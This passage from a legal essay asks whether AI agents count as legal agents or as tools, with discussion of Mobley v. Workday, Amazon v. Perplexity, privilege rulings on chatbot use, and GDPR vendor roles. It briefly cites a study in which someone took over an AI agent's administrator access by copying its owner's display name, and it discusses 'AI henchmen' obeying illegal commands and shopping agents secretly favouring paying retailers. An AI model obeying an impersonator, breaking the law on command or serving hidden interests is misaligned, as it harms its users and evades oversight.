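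The comment describes the position "at present," and Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks these words leave room for a different rule as technology advances. He also notes that the comment relies on a single article and omits earlier work on the other side. In 1997 John Fischer argued that the law should treat a computer like a human legal agent if a business uses it as one. In 2018 Matthew Scherer added that under agency law, legal agents are already expected to use discretion and sometimes to disobey.

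Simon Chesterman replies, in a passage Kolt also quotes, that agency law would stop being useful just when an AI system becomes hard to control. Acts outside a legal agent's authority generally do not bind the principal, so a business could disown whatever it had not told its AI agent to do. This is a good reason to keep the instrumentality rule, at least for contracts. Under that rule, a shop cannot cancel a sale by claiming that its vending machine exceeded its authority.

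Contract law reaches much the same result by statute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by almost every state, including California, covers "electronic agents," meaning programs that start or answer transactions without a person's review. Two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if nobody at either company has looked at the terms. Despite the name, an electronic agent is not a legal agent. The drafters' commentary calls it a tool of the person who uses it, but adds that courts might read the definition differently if AI allowed programs to act autonomously.

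If a shopper's AI agent orders forty pizzas instead of four, the shopper is therefore probably bound, unless an ordinary contract defense such as mistake applies. The Act lets people undo some errors they make themselves, such as typing the wrong number, when they deal with another person's electronic agent and it gives them no chance to correct the error. This rule doesn't cover errors made by the shopper's own AI agent.

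These rules work well when only one person uses the program. They are harder to apply to Eliza Taylor's call, because Domino's used the AI agent to take orders while ConverseNow ran it on its own servers and allegedly used the calls to improve it.

### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the case about the bereavement discount, did not raise this difficulty. The only parties were the airline and the passenger, and the tribunal did not need to decide whether a chatbot can be a legal agent. It found that Air Canada had carelessly given Moffatt false information. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada pointed out that another page stated the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another.

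This is effectively the instrumentality rule, although the decision does not use that name. It is weak authority because it comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts. The tribunal also based the airline's liability on the airline's own lack of care, so the case does not settle whether a careful business is liable when its chatbot still gives wrong advice.

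### Workday as the employers' legal agent

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent even though the software cannot. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that the tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, who also decided *Ambriz*, let most of his case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, proceed.

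Federal laws against employment discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. Workday said it was only a software vendor. Judge Lin held that a vendor can be an employer's legal agent if the employer has delegated to it a function employers traditionally perform, such as rejecting applicants. Mobley submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggested no human had made the decision.

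At the hearing, Judge Lin asked Workday to consider a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that employers using the tool could be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew about this. Judge Lin concluded that nobody would be liable unless the vendor were liable as a legal agent.

Not every vendor becomes a legal agent this way. Suppose an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out older applicants. Law and the Workplace (2024) explains that under Judge Lin's reasoning, the spreadsheet's vendor is not the employer's legal agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

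Judge Lin also saw no basis in the statutes for distinguishing between "an automated agent versus a live human one." Mobley sued Workday, though, and Workday would have to pay if he won, so her wording does not imply that the screening software was itself a legal agent.

The decision departs from ordinary agency law. Under the Restatement, a legal agent works subject to the principal's control. Workday was allegedly not under its customers' tight control, and Judge Lin treated this as a reason to hold it liable, because pressure on the customers might not correct its behavior. Her test therefore depends on what the employer delegated, and it comes from statutes that expressly mention legal agents. A court could accept her test and still find that the same vendor has no power to make contracts for its customers.

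*Mobley* also reverses the usual direction of liability. In the last section's example, the store owner pays for the clerk's mistake, whereas Workday would pay for its own part in its clients' hiring. In June 2026 Judge Lin took the same view of California's employment discrimination law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability.

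No one has yet proved that Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join Mobley's age claim only if an employer had switched on Workday's AI features and those features had processed their applications, as Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*. The court regarded Workday's software as no different from a spreadsheet if it merely applied criteria the employer had chosen.

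The latest rulings came in July 2026. The judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The court also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. Strydom reports that a hearing on whether the case can proceed as a full class action is due on March 9, 2027.

### A shopper's tool on Amazon

A consumer's AI agent raises the same issue. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user has agreed to this, but Amazon has not. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter its store, and Perplexity chose not to have the Assistant identify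 itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. It had to show that Perplexity itself had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that the Assistant acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers, so its acts are Perplexity's. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without making Apple a visitor to the store.

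In March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit canceled that order on August 4. The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person, and Judge Milan Smith wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person." The shopper, not Perplexity, used it to enter Amazon's site. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

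Judge Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, because the statute is mainly criminal. He warned that if Perplexity were a hacker, prosecutors might be able to charge its users with helping it.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

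The ruling is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" might suggest. Judge Smith decided only that, on the evidence so far, Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had accessed its servers. He left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's conduct in other contexts, such as tort claims, and whether, on other facts, it might control the Assistant so closely that it would itself be accessing Amazon's servers. A vendor that ran the whole browser on its own computers would have a weaker defense, because those computers would contact Amazon directly.

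The case also shows that calling an AI agent a tool does not determine whose tool it is. The shopper chose the task, and Perplexity's servers worked out the steps. Judge Smith could choose between the shopper and Perplexity because liability under the statute depends on who entered a computer. A wiretap claim would depend on who learned the contents of a communication, so the screenshots on Perplexity's servers could count against the company.

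### Agency law as a guide to design

Several scholars think agency law is useful even if no AI agent is a legal agent. When Kolt writes that AI agents "are not mere tools, but actors," he is describing what the systems can do. He does not argue that they have a legal status, so his statement does not necessarily contradict Judge Smith. He borrows from agency law and the economics of delegation to identify what can go wrong.

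Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The user cannot easily see what the AI agent knows or does. The instruction leaves it unclear which methods are acceptable, whose interests the AI agent should protect when they conflict, and whether it may pass work to other agents. People who hire human legal agents face the same problems, which he groups under information, authority, loyalty and delegation.

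Kolt is less confident about the usual remedies. Commissions and the threat of lawsuits can influence a salesperson, but they don't affect software in the same way, and a human supervisor cannot keep up with an AI agent that works very fast or makes decisions nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore wants rules that make the operation of AI agents more visible and divide liability among the companies and people who design, operate and use them. He would also require AI agents to respect society's interests as well as their users'.

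Deven Desai, a law professor, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, both at Georgia Tech, are more optimistic. Their paper *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) treats agency law as a specification, a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, which engineers can satisfy by their own methods.

In their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) explain that lawyers and computer scientists both know instructions are always incomplete. Agency law fills the gaps with implied authority. For example, a travel agent asked to book a hotel may normally pay the deposit too, even if the client didn't mention it. Computer scientists try to fill the gaps through value alignment, which means training a system to do what people want even when its stated goal is imperfect. The two fields match less well on loyalty, the duty to disclose information, and the treatment of people an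 AI agent deals with. Riedl and Desai find that computer scientists have paid too little attention to all three.

Desai and Riedl address the problem of authority partly through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. An airline's API can accept bookings and reject any other request from an AI agent. They consider such limits arguably stronger than the ways the law disciplines human legal agents.

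This is convincing for AI agents that work through APIs. But Comet's Assistant works through the shopper's browser, as a person would, and Amazon went to court because its technical measures had not kept the Assistant out. An API also protects the company that designs it. It can stop an AI agent from making a forbidden booking, but not from choosing the permitted booking that pays the agent's vendor the most.

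### Too many people in control

Christina Lee considers the developer's influence a central problem for agency law. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025), she argues that a developer has "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over an AI agent that supposedly acts for its user. Unlike an ordinary principal, who gives instructions openly and receives the benefit of the work, a shadow principal shapes the work without appearing in the transaction. Lee finds that current agency law cannot adequately deal with shadow principals, but she would adapt its existing tools rather than abandon them.

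Cheong, Hua and colleagues are more skeptical. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, they conclude that it is uncertain who "the principal" of an AI agent is. Agency law assumes a pair, one principal and one legal agent, and even a long chain of human legal agents is made up of such pairs. But an AI agent responds at once to the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who wrote its standing instructions and the user who gives it a task. The user cannot see or change most of these influences.

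That conclusion seems too strong. An earlier draft, *Agents Aren't Agents*, gives examples. A traveler who asks an airline's AI agent for a cheap flight is the airline's customer, not its principal. A novice writer who hires LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose AI agents pitch manuscripts to publishers, is the principal, and LitAI is the legal agent. In both cases the companies' roles are fairly clear, and only the software lacks a legal role. The uncertainty is greater for a product like Comet, whose vendor neither sells the goods nor plainly promises to represent the shopper.

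Cheong and colleagues also argue that AI agents cannot perform a legal agent's duties. A legal agent must keep the principal informed, but AI agents are poor at predicting even what a job will cost. In one study they cite, the computing used for the same programming task varied up to thirtyfold between runs. A legal agent must obey the principal, but in another study someone gained administrator access to an AI agent just by copying its owner's display name.

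Better engineering may fix such failures, so the stronger objection is that an AI agent has nothing to lose. A human broker who cheats a client risks her income and reputation, but an AI agent has neither, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make it loyal. The client could sue the companies involved, though Cheong and colleagues warn that it may be very hard to prove which one caused the harm. They suggest that legislators could give each company its own duties, as the law on investment advisers does, or require a company that holds the relevant records to prove it was not responsible.

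### Duties without personhood

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter instead propose placing some legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights or making them legal persons. An AI agent working for a government, for example, would have a duty to obey criminal and constitutional law and to refuse an official's illegal order.

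Lee worries that an AI agent will serve its user too little, because its developer has other interests. O'Keefe and his co-authors have almost the opposite worry, that "AI henchmen" will serve their users too faithfully and break the law on command. Some influence from the developer is desirable here, because it is how the AI agent learns to refuse such commands. A rule that required only undivided loyalty to the user would remove that protection.

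The proposed duties could work even if AI agents do not fear punishment, because they would give engineers a standard to build to and let a court find an AI agent's conduct unlawful before deciding which person or company should answer for it. Courts now have trouble finding such conduct unlawful because most laws apply only to persons. No American court has adopted the idea. Even with these duties, an AI agent would not be a legal agent, because it could not agree to act for anyone.

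Cheong and colleagues list O'Keefe and his co-authors among the scholars who would make AI providers vicariously liable, as employers are. Cheong and colleagues doubt that the rule would transfer well to AI. Courts decide what falls within the scope of a job by asking about things like drunkenness or personal motives, which software does not have.

### Serving two masters

Agency law has long had rules for people who serve more than one master. The borrowed-servant rule covers a worker whom one business lends to another. In *Charles v. Barrett*, a New York case from 1922, a trucking business supplied the Post Office with a van and a driver. Postal workers loaded and sealed the van but did not supervise the driving. When the driver caused an accident, the court held that he was still the trucking business's servant, because it had not given up control over how he drove. California courts can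 hold both businesses liable if they shared control.

This rule gives sensible results for accidents when applied by analogy to an AI agent. Domino's would be responsible for the false assurance about the sauce if it had left the nuts out of the ingredient list it supplied, and ConverseNow would be responsible if its software had misread a correct list. The court in *Mobley* similarly distinguished screening by Workday's AI from screening by an employer's own criteria.

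The borrowed-servant rule is less helpful for Lee's problem. The Post Office knew whose driver it had borrowed, and the only issue was who should pay an injured outsider. When a shopping agent favors retailers who pay its developer, the complaint comes from the user, who received worse service because of an arrangement she did not know about. The rule does not forbid this kind of divided loyalty.

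The rule on subagents is a closer fit. A subagent is someone whom a legal agent appoints to do part of the principal's work. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. The subagent must put the principal's interests ahead of the appointing agent's. *Agents Aren't Agents* rejects the idea that LitAI's software is a subagent with the writer as principal, because software cannot be liable to the writer and because the developer's instructions override the user's when they conflict. The draft concludes that LitAI itself must be the legal agent and take full responsibility.

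The company that supplied LitAI's underlying model can at least be sued, but it is probably not the subagent. A subagent must agree to act on the principal's behalf, and a company that sells the same model to thousands of businesses is unlikely to have agreed to represent any one business's clients. It is more like the manufacturer of LitAI's telephones, except that its choices in training can affect what LitAI's AI agents say.

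Lee's problem most resembles the case of a real estate broker who secretly takes money from the seller while working for the buyer. Under agency law, a legal agent may serve someone else with a conflicting interest only if the principal knows the important facts and consents. If the vendor of a shopping agent were its user's legal agent, taking hidden payments from retailers would clearly breach this rule.

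The difficulty is showing that the vendor is a legal agent at all. It must have agreed to act for the user and under her control, and it will say that it only sold her software. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that even when a provider is the user's legal agent, its terms of service often limit what she can recover. *Mobley* suggests looking at the job the vendor has taken over. A shopper who lets an AI agent choose and buy a product has handed over more judgment than someone who sorts prices in a spreadsheet. But Judge Lin could rely on statutes that make employers' legal agents liable, and shoppers have no equivalent statutes.

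Lee is therefore right that present law leaves a gap. The duties would fit shadow principals quite well, but courts have no settled way to decide when a vendor owes those duties.

### The duty not to use a principal's information

The closest rule in agency law to the capability test is Section 8.05 of the Restatement, which bars a legal agent from using the principal's confidential information for anyone else's purposes. Both rules address the risk that someone who receives information to do a job for another person will exploit it for other ends. Cheong and colleagues call it a straightforward breach of loyalty for an AI provider to collect users' interactions to train competing models. Taylor made a similar complaint about ConverseNow under a different law.

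The rules differ in most other respects.

| | Section 8.05 | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| What matters? | Whether the legal agent used or passed on the information for an outside purpose | Whether the vendor could use the conversation for its own purposes |
| Whom does the rule protect? | The principal | The people in the conversation |
| Whose consent is needed? | The principal's | Under section 631, that of all parties |
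| Does a contract matter? | Yes, it can permit or forbid a use | Courts have given little weight to contractual bans |
| What follows? | The legal agent has been disloyal, but is still a legal agent | The vendor is a third party and may be liable for wiretapping |

Section 8.05 forbids only actual use, so in that respect it is closer to the extension test. A vendor that stores a restaurant's calls but does not use them has not been disloyal, even if its engineers could open every recording.

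The remedies differ too. A disloyal legal agent may have to compensate the principal and give up any profit it made from the breach. If ConverseNow had misused Domino's confidential information, the money would go to Domino's. Taylor would get nothing under section 8.05 because she was not ConverseNow's principal.

The *Mobley* litigation shows that a company can perform a task for its customers without controlling the data involved. Workday may be its customers' legal agent because its software screens their applicants. But Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that when the plaintiffs asked for the applicants' data in May 2026, Judge Beeler, who had decided *Graham*, held that Workday did not control it because it had no legal right to obtain it from its customers on demand. The plaintiffs then argued that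 Workday at least possessed the data, which was on its servers. Strydom reports that the court disagreed in July, because the data was in separate, password-protected accounts that Workday's contracts barred it from freely accessing.

Those rulings concern which documents a company must produce in a lawsuit, so they do not bind a court in a wiretap case. In *Torres*, by contrast, Judge Breyer considered ActiveProspect's contractual promise irrelevant because its staff could log in anyway. A vendor in Workday's position might therefore lack control of the data for document production but be capable of using it under wiretap law.

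Section 8.05 and wiretap law overlap most when a consumer deploys an AI agent for herself. If the AI's vendor is her legal agent, section 8.05 protects her as a principal and section 631 protects her as a speaker. Under section 8.05, the vendor would need her consent to use her confidential information for its own purposes. Under section 631, it might need her consent to listen at all. The people she talks to are not principals, so if her AI agent records a call with a friend, the friend has to rely on wiretap law.

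## Does giving information to an AI system count as disclosing it to someone else?

Eliza Taylor says she did not know that an AI vendor had taken her call. Someone who types a legal problem into a chatbot knows they are using software, but may not think they are telling the company behind it. The question of whether they are comes up in two other bodies of law. Privilege law lets people keep certain communications and documents from their opponents in court. Data protection law limits what a company may do with personal information it handles for another company.

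### How people lose each protection

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. An opponent in a lawsuit cannot obtain them, however relevant they are. A client normally waives, or gives up, the privilege by voluntarily showing the communication to an outsider. If she forwards her lawyer's letter to a neighbor, she may have to give it to her opponent too.

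Work-product protection covers preparations for a lawsuit, such as a lawyer's notes about a witness. In federal civil cases, Rule 26(b)(3) protects documents that a party or its representative prepares "in anticipation of litigation." A judge can order a party to hand over some of this material if the opponent badly needs it and has no other reasonable way to get it. A party waives the protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary likely to obtain it. A litigant who shows her own case notes to a neighbor usually keeps the protection.

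A chatbot's vendor is therefore a greater threat to attorney-client privilege than to work-product protection.

### Heppner's reports

Bradley Heppner, a company executive, learned that he was the target of a federal investigation and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defense. He gave Claude information from his lawyers and later shared the reports with them, but they had not asked him to use it. A grand jury charged him with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, and he pleaded not guilty. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

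In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff of the Southern District of New York ruled that neither protection applied. He thought the fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. Some commentators had argued that typing into Claude is more like using an online word processor than talking to someone. Judge Rakoff replied that using a word processor does not make a document privileged either, and that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship."

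This reply is incomplete because it doesn't explain why Claude is different from an online word processor. A client who writes to her lawyer in such a program does not normally lose the privilege, even if the software company stores the letter.

Judge Rakoff's second reason, which comes closer to an explanation, was that Heppner could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and might disclose them to others, including government regulators. Rakoff made no finding that Anthropic had trained on these exchanges or shown them to anyone, so his conclusion rested on what the company had reserved the right to do.

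Judge Rakoff found the third reason less clear-cut. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude to talk to them, but he had done so on his own initiative. The judge therefore asked whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude, and noted that Claude disclaims giving any.

Judge Rakoff also held that Heppner waived any privilege in what his lawyers had told him when he shared it with "Claude and Anthropic." Because the judge named both, it is unclear whether he thought software alone could count as an outsider. The question made no difference in this case, because Anthropic collected whatever Heppner typed.

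Judge Rakoff rejected the work-product claim on a separate ground, that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking and Heppner's lawyers had neither requested the reports nor supplied the strategy in them. He held that the protection had never applied, and he did not rely on Anthropic's terms for that part of the ruling. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs in on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) instead describes *Heppner* as holding that sharing material with AI waives work-product protection.

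### Warner's chats

On February 10, 2026, the day Judge Rakoff announced his decision in court, a magistrate judge in the Eastern District of Michigan protected a litigant's use of ChatGPT in *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026). Sohyon Warner was suing two companies without a lawyer. The companies asked for everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit and argued that she had waived any work-product protection by using ChatGPT.

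Judge Anthony Patti refused the request because it came too late and the material was at best marginally relevant. He also found that the material was Warner's work product, and that she had not disclosed it to an adversary or made an adversary likely to get it. He added that ChatGPT and similar programs are "tools, not persons," even if they have administrators in the background.

The result did not depend on the remark about tools. Even if OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, counted as a person and Warner had disclosed her chats to it, it was not her opponent. Judge Patti did not examine OpenAI's terms, which would matter under his test only if they made the chats likely to reach the companies she was suing.

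### Why the results differ

The two rulings differ mostly because they apply different doctrines. Anthropic's terms mattered in *Heppner* because attorney-client privilege requires confidentiality. Judge Patti applied the waiver rule for work product, and he cited an earlier decision that disclosure to a third party does waive attorney-client privilege. A judge could accept both rulings on waiver and find that giving information to the same vendor defeats attorney-client privilege but not work-product protection.

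The facts also matter, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without them, while Warner represented herself. Heppner's case was criminal, whereas Rule 26(b)(3), which expressly covers material a party prepares, applies to civil cases.

But judges also disagree about the law. In *Shih v. Petal Card* (2021), a civil case, another judge in the same New York court had protected a litigant's material even though no lawyer had directed the work. Judge Rakoff wrote that he disagreed with that decision, and he would apparently require a lawyer's involvement in some civil cases as well.

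### Later rulings

Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, followed *Warner* in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan was suing his former employer without a lawyer. Judge Braswell accepted that public AI tools collect users' data for training, but did not think this ended all expectation of privacy. She pointed out that Google has access to millions of people's emails, yet courts have still recognized privacy in emails that a provider stores. She thought the case for privacy was arguably stronger for chatbots, because their designers build them to invite candid conversation.

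This directly challenges Judge Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality, although *Morgan* did not concern attorney-client privilege. A federal court in New Mexico adopted the same approach in April, according to Charlotin's *AI Privilege*, a database of rulings. On June 3 the Texas Business Court also sided with *Warner* and *Morgan*. Judge Grant Dorfman privately reviewed a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations and held that such conversations can be work product under Texas's broad rules, according to Foley & Lardner.

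Thirteen days later, a Massachusetts court reached the opposite conclusion in *Shealy v. Seaside Investments*, a dispute over the sale of a gas station. Earl Wade Shealy had forwarded his romantic partner, Debbi Fields, a letter alleging default. She uploaded documents to ChatGPT, had it write a response and emailed him the results. Nixon Peabody's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026) explains that the judge ordered the plaintiffs to hand over this material because Fields was not Shealy's representative and no lawyer had directed her. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2026), the judge called the issue a "matter of first impression," meaning that no earlier decision had settled it.

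The judge held that the plaintiffs could not rely on *Warner* or *Morgan* because the litigants in those cases had no lawyers. She also rejected the argument that ChatGPT's output deserved the stronger protection the law gives a representative's opinions. She wrote that AI is "a tool, not a person," so its output does not reveal what a lawyer or other representative thinks.

Describing AI as a tool, in almost the same words, has helped the vendor in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the user in *Warner* and the user's opponent in *Shealy*. The reasoning in *Warner* was that a tool cannot receive a disclosure, and in *Shealy* that it cannot have opinions worth protecting. Neither point settles whether a given chat reveals the user's thinking, as chats often do.

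The most recent of these decisions gives less weight to the technology. The Fontainebleau hotel in Miami Beach is suing Shmuley Boteach, a rabbi and media personality, for defamation, and wanted his AI chats about the hotel. Boteach asked the court to protect all his communications with AI platforms. In October 2026 a Florida magistrate judge refused, but held that work-product protection can cover AI chats even if no lawyer directed them. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that Boteach must show that he prepared each document for litigation. According to Law360's *Fontainebleau Wins Access To Some Of Rabbi's AI Chats*, the hotel may obtain some of the chats because they could show whether he meant to harm it.

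This is probably the best approach to work product in civil cases. Rule 26(b)(3) protects a party's own preparations and does not mention a lawyer's direction. A litigant who plans her case in a notebook can claim the protection, and it would be odd if she lost it by using a chatbot that is unlikely to pass her notes to her opponent.

### When a lawyer needs a helper

Involving an outsider does not always endanger attorney-client privilege. Louis Kovel, a former federal tax agent, worked for a law firm and refused to answer a grand jury's questions about a client. A trial judge held him in contempt because he was not a lawyer. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the federal appeals court in New York overturned that ruling and sent the case back for more fact-finding.

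The appeals court compared an accountant to an interpreter. A client who speaks no English can talk to his lawyer through an interpreter without losing attorney-client privilege, and a lawyer may need an accountant in the same way to understand a client's finances. The Kovel rule therefore protects confidential communications with a helper if their purpose is to get the lawyer's advice, but not if the client only wants the accountant's advice.

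Judge Rakoff suggested that the rule might cover AI. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, Claude might arguably have been "akin to a highly trained professional who may act as a lawyer's agent." Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* calls this an invitation to lawyers. The suggestion is hard to reconcile with the rule that software cannot be a legal agent, so a court might have to treat the vendor as the helper, or the software as the lawyer's own equipment.

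A lawyer's direction would also not solve the confidentiality problem, because Anthropic's privacy policy would have been the same whoever suggested using Claude. A careful lawyer would therefore choose a service whose terms keep the conversation confidential. Nixon Peabody similarly recommends that lawyers direct the work or that clients use a business service with suitable data protections.

Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the ruling flawed and argue that under it, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose the privilege. The example is apt because the Kovel rule is modeled on interpreters. A client who translates a message to his lawyer wants the lawyer's advice, so he differs from Heppner on the third of Judge Rakoff's reasons. But if the translator's vendor has a privacy policy like Anthropic's, the second reason applies to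 him just as strongly. That seems too harsh on someone who could not otherwise talk to his lawyer.

NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling by arguing that people converse with generative AI. This describes Heppner's use of Claude better than the word processor comparison does, since he wanted help with his defense and not just a place to write it down. The argument is less persuasive for translation, where the client is conversing with the lawyer and the software only translates what they say.

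The Kovel rule gives more weight to a helper's purpose than wiretap law's capability test does. A human interpreter remembers what she hears and could repeat it to anyone, but her client keeps the privilege because she is there to help him talk to his lawyer. The extension test treats vendors similarly. However, the client knows the interpreter is in the room, while Taylor did not know about ConverseNow.

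### Uploading an opponent's documents

Litigants often receive confidential documents from the other side under a protective order, which limits what they may do with the documents. A litigant who uploads them to a chatbot risks exposing someone else's secrets. Courts have been stricter about this than about litigants uploading their own notes.

In *Morgan*, Judge Braswell protected Morgan's AI-assisted preparation but made him name any AI tool he had used with his former employer's confidential documents. She then barred both sides from uploading such documents to an AI tool unless a contract forbids the provider to train on them, limits disclosure to what is essential to the service, and requires deletion on request. She acknowledged that this would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage.

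Judge Braswell thus accepts a vendor's contractual promise as enough, but Judge Breyer in *Torres* dismissed such a promise as irrelevant to ActiveProspect's capability. The difference is partly explained by the settings. The party who uploads a document in *Morgan* must keep written proof of the vendor's promise and answers to the court if it has none, while the visitors to Prudential's website had no such assurance.

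Other courts distinguish between "open" and "closed" AI tools. In March 2026 a federal court in Kansas barred the parties in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* from putting any documents from discovery into open tools, partly because they could not retrieve data once a vendor had trained on it, according to Charlotin. A British tribunal had gone further in November 2025, when it observed that a lawyer who puts a client's letters into ChatGPT places them "on the internet in the public domain" and waives privilege. That overstates the risk, because a vendor does not publish a conversation by storing it or even training on it.

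### When a processor becomes a controller

Under data protection law, the answer depends on the vendor's purpose in using the data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a restaurant in Dublin hired a vendor to answer its phone, the restaurant would normally be the controller and the vendor its processor. The vendor could then use callers' data only on the restaurant's documented instructions.

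If a processor breaks this rule and determines the purposes and means of processing for itself, Article 28(10) treats it as a controller "in respect of that processing." For example, if the Dublin vendor used the calls without permission to train a model that it sells to other restaurants, it would become a controller for the training but remain a processor for taking orders. Wiretap law doesn't divide a vendor's role in this way, so a vendor is either a third party to a call or not.

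As a controller, the vendor must have its own lawful reason for the training, tell callers about it and answer to regulators. It may also owe compensation to people it harms. Even with the restaurant's permission, the vendor would not necessarily remain a processor, because a company that uses data for its own purposes fits the definition of a controller. In 2022 guidance, France's data protection authority said that a client can sometimes authorize its processor to reuse data, but that the processor is then a controller for the new use.

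Article 28(10) resembles the extension test in that a processor does not become a controller merely because it could misuse the data. The GDPR deals with the risk of misuse in other ways, such as by requiring processors to keep data secure and to let their clients audit them. Those audits partly answer the objection that a caller cannot check a contract between two companies.

### California's exception for improvement

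California's Consumer Privacy Act has a similar category, the service provider, which is a company that handles personal information for a business under a written contract restricting how it uses that information. If a business gives customers' data to a company that is not a service provider, that may count as a sale, which customers have a right to stop.

Section 7050 of the regulations under this act gives vendors more freedom to use data than the GDPR does. A service provider may use a client's data internally to build or improve its services to that client, even if the contract does not mention this purpose. But it may not use the data to perform services for someone else.

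The regulations use the example of a company that sends marketing emails to show which uses are allowed. The company may study how one client's customers respond to the emails and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list to send emails for another business.

By analogy, ConverseNow could probably use Taylor's call to make its speech recognition more accurate and then offer the better system to other restaurants, but it could not use her phone number and order history to advertise for a competing pizza chain. A model that memorized her details and output them to another client would be a harder case, because the improvement to the model would be hard to separate from her data.

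The table compares the likely status of a vendor that answers a restaurant's phone, has a proper contract with the restaurant, and could use the recordings for its own purposes.

| What the vendor does with the calls | GDPR | California privacy regulations | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves only the restaurant's own system, on its instructions | Processor | Service provider | Third party |
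| Improves a model that it offers to all its clients | Controller for the training | Probably still a service provider | Third party |
| Uses callers' details to advertise for another business | Controller for the advertising | Breaks the limits on service providers | Third party |
| Obeys a contract that forbids any use of its own | Processor | Service provider | Third party |

The capability test gives the same answer in every row because it does not depend on what the vendor does. Under the other two laws, a vendor benefits from limiting its own use of the calls, but an outsider may find it hard to discover what the vendor does with its recordings.

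Two California laws can therefore classify the same vendor differently for the same conduct. ConverseNow could not rely on section 7050 to defeat Taylor's wiretap claim, because the privacy act provides that if it conflicts with another law, the one that better protects consumers' privacy prevails. A vendor that improved its product as the regulations allow could still be liable to a caller under CIPA.

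## Do vendor-side training and persistent memory make the vendor a separate party?

When an AI agent answers a restaurant's phone, the caller's words pass through several systems, and the vendor's access to those words differs by system. A promise not to train on calls covers only one of these systems.

### The path of a phone call

Suppose the restaurant's AI agent runs on its vendor's servers. The vendor's software turns the caller's speech into text and combines it with the agent's standing instructions and anything the agent has stored about her. An AI model writes a reply from this, and the software speaks it aloud. If the vendor rents the model from another company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, through an API, the caller's words reach two outside companies.

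| Stage | Can the vendor read the words? | Can it keep them? | Can it reuse them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing: the model produces a reply | Its software must | Only if it saves a copy | Only if it saves a copy |
| Logs: records for detecting misuse and fixing faults | Yes, unless it has locked itself out | Often for about 30 days | Yes, while they last |
| Memory store: facts or transcripts for later calls | When the agent looks them up, and at other times if it has access | Often until someone deletes them | Yes, if it has access |
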